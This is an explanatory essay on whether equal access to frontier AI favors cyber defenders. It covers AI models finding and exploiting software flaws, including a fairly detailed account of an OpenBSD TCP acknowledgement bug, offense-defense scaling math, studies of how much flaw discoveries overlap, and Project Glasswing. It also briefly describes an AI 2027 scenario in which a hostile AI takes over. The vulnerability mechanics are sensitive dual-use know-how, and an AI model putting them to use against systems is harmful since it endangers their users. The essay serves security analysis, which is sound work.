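# Does equal access to frontier AI favor defenders as AI keeps improving?

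## The argument that equal AI favors defenders, and its terms

In computer security, attackers try to make systems misbehave and defenders try to stop them. Both now use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, to search software for flaws. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws and build working attacks from them with little human help. Anthropic offered it first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software. The launch intensified an older dispute. Some security experts hold that if attackers and defenders have equally capable AI, defenders have the advantage because they can find and fix flaws first and have more resources. The main objection is that AI keeps improving. Each stronger model may expose flaws that the last one missed, so defenders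 who gain a lead one year could lose it the next.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, the sender numbers the bytes it sends and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. An extension proposed in 1996 lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so that the sender resends only the missing bytes. OpenBSD, an operating system known for security and often used on firewalls and routers, adopted the extension in 1998. Its code keeps a list of the gaps, shrinking or deleting them as new acknowledgements cover them and adding any new gap to the end of the list.

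*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes two mistakes in that code. The first is that the code checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible but never checks the start, which usually does no harm. The second matters only if a single acknowledgement deletes the last remaining gap and also adds a new one. The code then tries to attach the new entry to one that no longer exists, writes to an invalid address and crashes the machine. This requires the start of the range to be at or below the start of the gap and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. An attacker can meet these seemingly contradictory conditions because sequence numbers have 32 bits and wrap around. OpenBSD decides whether *a* comes before *b* by checking whether *a* − *b*, computed as a signed 32-bit number, is negative,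 which works only while the two numbers are within 2³¹ of each other. Since the code doesn't check the start of the range, an attacker can place it about 2³¹ away, which makes both comparisons come out true and triggers the crash.

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a defect that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not allow. This one had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. The Anthropic team found it by putting the source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated environment and asking Mythos Preview, in a short paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model then read code, formed guesses and tested them on its own. A thousand such runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

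An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Here it is a specially built acknowledgement that crashes any OpenBSD machine answering over TCP. Mythos Preview also wrote a far more powerful exploit, which gave an outsider full control of a server running FreeBSD, a related operating system.

OpenBSD's flaw now has a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability. But a patch protects only the machines that have it, and anyone who studies it can work out where the flaw was. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users having it installed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) studies this gap in the web browser Firefox, whose security fixes become public before the update that contains them ships.

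A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before the maker has a fix. Carlini and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any previously undiscovered flaw, even one that a defender finds first. By the narrower definition, the OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day only if an attacker found it before Anthropic did.

### What equal access does and does not include

*Equal access*, also called symmetric access, means that attackers and defenders can use equally capable models at the same time and on comparable terms. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how AI labs should release models, describes a game in which a lab first chooses a release policy, which determines how much each side can use the new model. The attacker and defender then play against each other. Access is equal when the policy treats both sides alike.

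Labs do not fully control how equal access to AI is. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes between capability that a few organizations keep to themselves, services whose providers can only partly police their customers, and models so widespread that nobody can restrict or observe their use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, spread most widely. When an open-weight model matches the best restricted one, access is nearly equal whether or not the labs want it to be.

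A *head start* is the time during which defenders have a model and attackers have nothing comparable. Anthropic's release plan for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start, and Mosk (2026) used it in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* to study what early access does for the firms that get it. Good results from such a period are evidence about head starts, and applying them to equal access requires further argument. The size of this head start is also open to question. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a generally available OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, comparable in capability to Mythos Preview, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

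Equal access also does not mean equal skill. The Anthropic team had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, ran many copies in parallel on different files, and used a final copy to weed out trivial reports. Carlini and colleagues found that people need time to learn such methods, and they expect the advantage to go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools. But the same tools can shrink differences in skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Attackers may also find it easier to start using AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not share.

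Two parties who pay the same price per query can still afford very different numbers of queries, and Lohn notes that a cheap, weaker model may beat a better one if the outcome depends on the number of attempts. Defenders also differ greatly from one another. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who "us" is in the claim that AI will defend us, and points to abandoned software packages, small teams and ordinary people with phones.

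### Why a lasting advantage matters

The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent a successful attack. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in international relations in 1978 as a way to assess how likely states are to fight. A rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs about three times the defender's forces. In computer security, the common belief is that attackers have the advantage, though Lohn finds no consensus. He also doubts that anyone can define a single balance for the field, since people use the term for money spent, damage done, power to coerce, and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords.

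*Defense dominance* is a stronger condition, a lasting state in which well-run defense defeats nearly all attacks at a cost defenders can bear. Suppose every large software maker used a new model to find flaws in its code, fixed them, and saw successful attacks fall for twelve months. The balance would have moved toward defense, but whether defense had become dominant would depend on what happened as later models were released.

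The distinction matters most to people who want advanced AI to turn out safely without any single actor controlling it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to a scenario in which a hostile AI wipes out humanity by asking what would happen if both sides had AI's powers. People who worry about very dangerous technologies often assume that the only remedy is a hegemon, an actor strong enough to watch everybody else. Buterin thinks this approach cannot work in a world without a hegemon, and that a powerful AI could take over such top-down defenses and use them to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". If this protection works even against attackers with equally good AI, nobody needs to keep the best AI out of everyone else's hands, but if it fails, the case for a single gatekeeper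 becomes much harder to resist.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armor is preferable where it is feasible, but that sometimes it is not. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thought AI six months behind would be good enough, since both an AI takeover and building physical defenses at scale would take years. Equal access removes the lag they disagreed about, but some things may still be too hard to armor, as Kokotajlo argued.

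### The five premises and the plateau objection

Written out as steps, the argument for defenders runs as follows.

1. Attackers and defenders have equally capable AI.
2. Defenders use it to find the flaws in their systems before attackers do.
3. Defenders fix those flaws, and get the fixes installed, before attackers use them.
4. Defenders can outspend attackers on this work.
5. The resulting gains last as AI improves.

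The conclusion is that equal access leads to defense dominance. Premise 4 supports premises 2 and 3, since a side with more money can search more code and hire more people to repair it. Premises 1 to 4 would be enough for defenders to do well for a year, but only premise 5 makes their advantage last.

The plateau objection concerns premise 5. A *capability jump* occurs when a new model can find or exploit flaws that earlier models could not, at a similar cost. Mythos Preview brought one. Carlini and colleagues tested it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on turning known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's outer layers of protection.

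After a company has searched its software with the best model available and repaired every flaw the model found, the flaws that remain are those the model missed. *Reopening* occurs when a stronger model finds serious flaws in a system that earlier models had already searched and defenders had repaired. Under equal access, attackers receive the stronger model on the same day as defenders, so the race to find and fix flaws starts again with each jump in capability. On this view, the race can end only after a *capability plateau*, a lasting halt, or near halt, in the growth of the AI capabilities that matter for attack and defense.

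The objection would fail if later models found so few flaws that reopening the race hardly mattered, or if defenders won each new race so quickly that attackers gained almost nothing from it. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin, who has analyzed the public evidence on Mythos Preview with the research organization Epoch AI, asks whether searches will become so thorough that few flaws remain, or whether each generation of models will keep finding more elaborate ones. He calls both positions reasonable but leans toward the first. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed.

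### Who holds which view

The most confident case for defenders comes from Bobby Holley of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026. Until now, Holley writes, software makers could not eliminate exploits, so they tried to make them too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker typically has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the compartment itself. Mozilla also looks for flaws by fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program large amounts of varied input and watches for crashes. But fuzzing misses some flaws that the best human researchers can find by reasoning about the code. Holley argues that this gap favors attackers, because they can spend months of expert effort on a single flaw, and that a model that reasons about code as well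 as those experts closes the gap by making all flaws cheap to find.

Cheap discovery of flaws can help defenders more than attackers, even though it is cheap for both, because defenders can then afford to find every flaw. Suppose a program contains fifty serious flaws and each takes an expert three months to find. An attacker needs only one and pays for three months of work, while a defender who wants all fifty pays for more than twelve years. If a model can find each flaw for $1,000, the attacker pays $1,000 and the defender pays $50,000. The defender still pays fifty times as much, but a software company can easily afford $50,000, and once it has repaired all fifty flaws, the attacker has none left to find. This argument assumes that the supply of flaws is limited, as Holley believes it is. He also rejects the forecast that future models will find wholly new kinds of vulnerability.

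Anthropic's own forecast is more guarded about the near future. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzing tools, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which became a standard part of defense. They write that attackers could gain more in the short term if labs release models carelessly. In the long run they expect defense to dominate, because defenders will direct resources more efficiently and models will remove flaws before new code ships. They also see no sign that the cyber capabilities of language models are about to level off. Anyone who accepts both forecasts therefore can't rely on an early plateau to support premise 5. Neither Anthropic nor Mozilla is disinterested, since Anthropic sells these models and Mozilla had early use of one.

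Schneier, who has no such tie, agreed with Mozilla conditionally. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he wrote that the technology favors defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Large organizations test updates before installing them, because an update can break the systems it is supposed to protect. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, also from April 2026, he argued that defenders gain if AI can write and test patches fast enough to shorten this delay, and that otherwise attackers keep that time to exploit flaws. By September, attackers seemed to have even more time. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relayed a developer's report that the developer's own AI agents had found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before any public patch existed.

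Schneier's long-run view is nearly the opposite of the plateau objection. In his May 2026 essay, he expected a more dangerous period first, because many systems cannot be patched or never are, and finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. But he thought defenders would eventually have the advantage because AI would keep getting better at writing secure software.

Other assessments are less optimistic about defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term because it can reduce the number of steps in their work, while monitoring and repair still require coordination between teams and systems. In the longer term, it says defenders may have a structural advantage because they can see into their own systems, provided they invest enough. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*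 (2025) reaches a similar view and says the eventual shift toward defenders depends on a coordinated effort.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) warns that AI may come to favor attackers, partly because attackers can better tolerate unreliable systems and collateral damage, and partly because of the cost of running the strongest models. Lohn collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, considers how AI would change each, and concludes that the question has no single answer. In the shorter version published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he calls a defensive advantage possible but "far from guaranteed".

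| Source | Nearer term | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Heavy repair work | Defenders can win decisively |
| Carlini and colleagues | Attackers could gain | Defense dominates |
| Schneier | More dangerous | Defenders have the advantage |
| Chauvin | Rough in 2026 and 2027 | Flaw-finding favors defense; AI-run intrusions may stay a problem |
| National Academies | Attackers likely gain | Defenders may gain, with investment |
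| *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* | Attackers likely gain | Could tip to defenders |
| CNAS | AI has helped defenders so far | May favor attackers; not predetermined |
| Lohn | No single answer | No single answer |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Uncertain | Depends partly on choices about access |

Most of these forecasts expect AI to cause trouble for defenders first and help them later. CNAS instead says that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, by letting them monitor more and respond faster, but that the newest and most capable systems could end this advantage.

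## What happens when both sides search better

Most forecasters expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later, and this can happen even when both sides improve at exactly the same rate. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens to a conflict when both sides invest more in it. In their simple models of land invasions and of the search for software flaws, rising investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive scaling. Investment can mean money, troops or searching power, so the result also covers better tools. A new AI model that lets everyone find twice as many flaws per day has the same effect as both sides hiring twice as many searchers.

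### Why the size of a conflict matters

Some older definitions of the offense-defense balance rule out such a change. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of offensive to defensive spending that an attacker needs to win. On that definition, if $3 million of offense is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe counter with the example of a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. They suggest that the defense might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

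Their invasion model works in a similar way. A front has points where the attacker might strike, each with room for a limited number of troops. To break through at a point, the attacker needs several times as many troops there as the defender has. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to capacity.

Suppose two equal armies face each other across ten points, and the attacker needs to outnumber the defender 2 to 1 at a point to break through. Measure troops in units of the largest force that fits at one point. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, 0.8 units break through when each army has one unit, and 1.2 units break through when each has two or three. With four units each, the number falls to 0.8. With five it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't bring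 more than one unit to any of them. They think the Normandy landings fit the model. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops over many beaches. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have comfortably held all the plausible beaches.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. In terms of software, they are:

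- A flaw that defenders have dealt with is nearly useless to attackers.
- With enough investment, defenders can deal with every flaw.
- At some lower level of investment, attackers are likely to find flaws that defenders have missed.
- Attackers fail if they have no usable flaw, and achieve something if they have at least one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Assume each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones could come closer to full coverage, since they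 can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn. For software, the condition requires defenders to be able to find practically all the flaws that attackers could find.

### Counting the flaws that attackers keep

In the software model, *N* is the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and *A* and *D* are the efforts of attacker and defender, in units that each find one flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is

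min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

The formula becomes simpler when both sides put in equal effort. The version below is derived from the paper's formula as an illustration, and neither it nor its numbers appear in the paper.

1. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, so *A* and *D* both equal *pN*.
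2. The defender misses that flaw with probability 1 − *p*.
3. The searches are independent, so the probability that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*).
4. Across all *N* flaws, attackers can expect to hold *N·p*·(1 − *p*) that defenders have missed.

For a system with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Probability of finding each flaw (*p*) | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers have | Share of attackers' finds that defenders missed |
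|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 990 | about 10 | 1% |

As both sides search better, the attackers' advantage grows until each side finds half the flaws. It then shrinks, because defenders already know about most of the flaws attackers find. Attackers hold 90 usable flaws at both *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, but they have to find 900 flaws to get them at *p* = 0.9, compared with 100 at *p* = 0.1, so each usable flaw takes nine times as much effort.

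Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 against looking for flaws at all, because attackers are unlikely to have found the ones that defenders find and fix, so fixing them hardly hurts attackers. He is nearly right at the low end of the table, where *p* = 0.1 and defenders fix only 10 of the attackers' 100 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept his reasoning at low levels of effort but reject it at high ones.

Even the bottom row may not be safe enough, because it leaves ten flaws and an attacker may need only one. At *p* = 0.999, attackers still hold one flaw on average and have none only 37 percent of the time. *p* has to reach about 0.9999 for a 90 percent chance that they hold none. How much this matters depends on the target. The arguments Lohn collected include both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every layer of defense. A few remaining flaws may not be enough for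 an attack that needs a separate flaw in each of several layers, as attacks on Firefox typically do.

### Do two searches find the same flaws?

The calculation so far treats the two searches as independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. If defenders have also found a share *c* of the flaws that attackers find, attackers keep *N·p*·(1 − *c*) flaws. Independence is the special case in which *c* equals *p*. With 1,000 flaws, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, attackers keep 100 flaws, compared with 250 under independence. This formula is again an illustration, but Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that more correlation between discoveries favors the defender.

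Overlap matters most in the early, dangerous phase. At *p* = 0.1, raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the number of flaws attackers can use from 90 to 20. At *p* = 0.9, at least 800 of the 900 flaws each side finds must be the same, so it matters less whether they search alike.

Some overlap arises because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws are easy and each side finds 90 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each side finds 10 percent. Each side still finds 500 flaws, but the defenders now find 410 of the attackers' 500, which makes *c* 0.82 and leaves attackers with 90. Overlap also arises because people look where others have already found flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that anyone who watched two well-known researchers report flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner would have known to look there for more. Ozment,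 whose dissertation tests independence on eight years of flaws in OpenBSD, writes that models of flaw discovery often fail to state or satisfy the assumption that discoveries are independent.

#### Before AI

Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity and critical flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and measured how often at least two independent parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. They included matches between Google's own automated testing and outsiders' reports, arguing that when a search tool is widely available, attackers probably use it too.

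*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, found much less overlap. It used the records of a private group that had developed more than 200 exploits over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues asked whether two parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker, and many of those parties were probably looking in the same places for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret stock of flaws with those that became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop exploits privately look for different flaws and use different methods, since automated testing often finds different flaws than reading code by hand does. About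 60 percent of the flaws in their RAND study were in closed-source products, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects.

Both rates are probably too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues had little chance of seeing later discoveries. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one. The blogger hboeck objected to the RAND figure because nobody can know how many flaws outsiders have found without seeing every party's secret zero-days. The data would have missed any outsider who found one of the group's flaws and kept quiet.

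The RAND figure is still the closer match to *c* for the contest between attackers and defenders, because the private group built exploits, as attackers do, and disclosure lets makers fix flaws. With *c* at about 0.06, attackers who find 500 flaws still have about 471 of them after a year, which is close to what Rescorla described.

#### With AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe guessed in 2019 that different highly optimized tools would find the same flaws more often than different people do. They suggested gauging the effect with data on how much the tools' findings overlap. Several 2026 studies provide such data.

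Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software twice each on a real codebase whose flaws were not public. Of the flaws found by at least one run in a pair, both runs found 35% to 83%, depending on the model. If the two runs find equally many flaws, this corresponds to a *c* of about 0.52 to 0.91. So a defender and an attacker who each run the same model once will share much of what they find, but in the worst case the defender will miss nearly half of what the attacker finds. In the example with 1,000 flaws and *p* = 0.5, attackers would keep about 46 flaws at the high end of overlap and about 240 at the low end, which is hardly better for defenders than if the two searches were independent.

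This is still far more overlap than Ablon and Bogart found among people, partly because every run examined the same set of about 150 candidate files, whereas human researchers choose among all the world's software.

Defenders can raise *c* by searching more than once. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical runs of an AI search of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, which are reports of possible flaws and may include false alarms. Together the runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, any three runs covered 75.8 percent of the total and any five covered 85.7 percent, so two more runs after the third added only about 24 findings. If a defender had run the search three times and an attacker had run it once, the attacker would have had about a dozen findings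 that the defender lacked.

Running one model repeatedly does not help with flaws that only another model can find. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 flaws across all their runs, but the most productive combination found only 60.4 percent of them in its two runs, so a defender who relied on it would have missed about 105 flaws that other models found. Another 14.3 percent or so were each found by exactly one model in its own searches. Cheaper models found some flaws that more expensive ones missed. Equal access to the single best model is therefore not enough, and defenders need to search with the range of models that attackers might use.

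Overlap also seems to be lowest for unusual flaws. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk ran AI searches of the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's conventional scanner had also flagged, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner had not flagged, 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared only once. Snyk sells the scanner, and an unmatched finding may be wrong, so the contrast may overstate how erratic the models are at finding real flaws. In data from before AI, overlap was also lower for the most severe flaws. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its researchers had rediscovered 16.9 percent of them, compared with 28.1 percent of flaws in the next tier. Even if the average *c* is high, *c* may therefore be lower for the flaws that attackers want most.

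### What the model assumes

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. But real software changes constantly, and both new features and repairs can introduce flaws. Suppose defenders have reached *p* = 0.99 on the old code, which leaves attackers about 10 flaws, and then ship an update with 100 new ones. Once each side has found half of the new flaws, attackers have gained another 25, more than they had left in the old code. *N* can also grow when the code stays the same, because it counts only the flaws that current tools can find, and a stronger model may find others. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

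Under the simple formula, the last flaw is also as easy to find as the first. If each search instead finds half of the remaining flaws, four searches leave about 6 percent of the original flaws and seven leave just under 1 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns like these do not undo the basic pattern, but reaching the safe end of the table takes more searches.

In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. Real defenders must first write, test and install a patch. If only a share *f* of the flaws that defenders find are fixed in time, attackers keep *N·p*·(1 − *f·p*). At *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5 that is 495 flaws, compared with 90 if every flaw defenders find is fixed in time. When *f* is one half or less, better searching on both sides helps attackers all the way to *p* = 1. The later, defensive half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern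 therefore depends on quick repair. Their model has only one round, so it can't represent such delays. They suspected that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not studied the question in depth.

Searching before release avoids the patching delay. If defenders find and fix 900 of 1,000 flaws before a product ships, and attackers then find 90 percent of the remaining 100, attackers still have 90 flaws to use. But they can't exploit the other 900, as they could if defenders were still patching them after release.

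Of these assumptions, equal effort varies most from one target to another. If defenders find 90 percent of 1,000 flaws and attackers find half, attackers keep 50 that defenders missed. If defenders find half and attackers find 90 percent, attackers keep 450. According to the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, the world spends considerably more on cyberdefense than on attack, but the fastest attackers can go after the slowest defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the scaling result to organizations that lag in security. A large software maker might already be past the peak while a small hospital, whose own software is rarely examined, is still approaching it.

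Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat everyone who wants a flaw patched as a single defender, but count each attacker separately. This is reasonable for a widely used program, where one person's report can lead to a patch for everybody, but it leaves out how much many attackers can find between them. If defenders find half of 1,000 flaws, and five attackers each independently find half, the attackers between them find about 484 of the 500 flaws that the defenders missed. That number shrinks as the attackers' searches overlap more.

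## Do defenders find flaws first?

The formula in the last section gave both sides the same chance of finding any given flaw for the same effort. But a company searching its own software should do better than an outsider, because it knows the software better and can start sooner. Premise 2, that defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do, depends on such advantages, since under equal access both sides use the same AI.

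### What each side has apart from AI

A company that sells closed-source software has the source code, while outsiders usually have only the compiled program and must work out what it does. Defenders of open-source software such as Firefox, Linux and OpenBSD don't have this advantage, because anyone can give the source code to a model.

Design documents help searchers find flaws that automatic tests miss. A model can confirm a memory error by making the program crash, but nothing crashes when an ordinary user opens a page meant only for administrators. To recognize that as a flaw, the searcher has to know who should have access. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits work with maintainers to find flaws in open-source software. Their engineers had models write tests from the software's specifications, and the tests exposed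 notable differences between what programs should do and what they did. Outsiders can do the same with a public specification, but not with a company's private design documents.

Developers can also search code before anyone depends on it. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google's developers had introduced three of them only days before the fix. V8 is open source, so an attacker could have seen the same changes, but would have had only those few days to use the flaws.

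Defenders can also work in the open, so they can ask the programmers what a piece of code is for, share results, and leave their tools with the project for use on every later version. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), engineers used an OpenAI model to build an extensive fuzzing setup for zlib, a widely used compression library. They estimate that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks. But they add that most attackers used to lack the expertise for such a campaign, and that this is no longer a barrier.

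People who can prove they are defenders may also get better models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), only verified defenders can get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. In one test, it turned known flaws into working exploits 39.5 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. This advantage depends on unequal access, so it can't support premise 2.

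Attackers have few of these advantages, but they can choose whom to attack and when. Mozilla has to search all of Firefox, while an attacker who finds nothing there can try another company's product. AI makes this choice of targets more valuable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so they can attack effectively without being expert hackers. An attacker can also keep a flaw secret until the right victim comes along. The private group in the RAND study kept its stock of exploits for years. The defender has to find the flaw before the attacker uses it, without knowing which flaw it is or when the attack will come.

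False alarms also waste more of defenders' time than attackers'. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that until a few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were worthless. Anyone could produce a plausible report with little effort, but maintainers had to spend a lot of time showing it was wrong. An attacker can drop a doubtful lead and try the next one.

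### Project Glasswing: defenders with a head start

The best evidence on what better AI does for defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and many had already had access for several weeks. IBM announced in May that it had joined. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, which it did not name.

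Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch to study how access changed the number of flaws that firms disclosed and the number that attackers exploited. His November 2026 paper covers the twelve partners and IBM. Other AI tools were improving at the same time and might have raised disclosures anyway, so he needed to compare firms that had the model with similar firms that did not.

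His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could ever join. They had weaker Chinese models. On a US government test that scores models by the share of attack goals they achieve, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

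Mosk's second comparison group was 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. He stopped that comparison at the end of May because some of the firms may have received access in June. Oracle, for example, disclosed about 28 flaws a month before the launch and more than 700 a month from June to September. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organizations at launch. If some of the 26 firms were among them, the April and May comparison understates the effect.

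*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose the Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half. The Chinese increase is used to estimate what would have happened without the model, so the method attributes only the remaining doubling to access. This works if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. Mosk found no significant difference in their trends in the months before access, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier. He also checked whether China had begun to suppress disclosures, which would have inflated the estimated effect, but Chinese firms published more flaws after the launch than before it.

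#### What the firms found

Mosk estimates that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms' in the six months after the launch, or 36 extra flaws per firm a month on top of an average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the typical flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The increase also went beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled.

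Two of Mosk's further checks give smaller estimates. The increase was only about 40 percent when measured against the 26 non-Chinese firms, though that comparison covers only the first two months and omits the period when disclosures rose most. Mosk also allowed for a separate effect from February on, when Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6 generally available, though Chinese firms could not use that model either. The increase tied to Mythos Preview was then about 63 percent. This split is rough because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, but some of the improvement may have come from Opus 4.6, which many attackers could also use.

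The firms' own security teams account for about a third of the rise. The average firm went from publishing about 4 internally found flaws a month before access to about 32 afterward, though a few very large vendors can dominate a plain average. Mosk's regression gives each firm's proportional change equal weight and estimates that internal finds rose roughly 80 percent relative to the Chinese firms.

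Individual outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but their reports of flaws in these companies' products also rose, from 11 to about 33 per firm a month. Most of the increase in outside reports came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. So even while the makers had the best model and knew their own code best, people with weaker tools kept finding flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. Attackers could presumably have found some of them too.

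Established researchers tended to move to other vendors' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, though part of this decline may have begun earlier. They also reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Attackers can also move to software whose makers are worse at finding flaws, but Mosk did not measure whether they did.

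#### What attackers did

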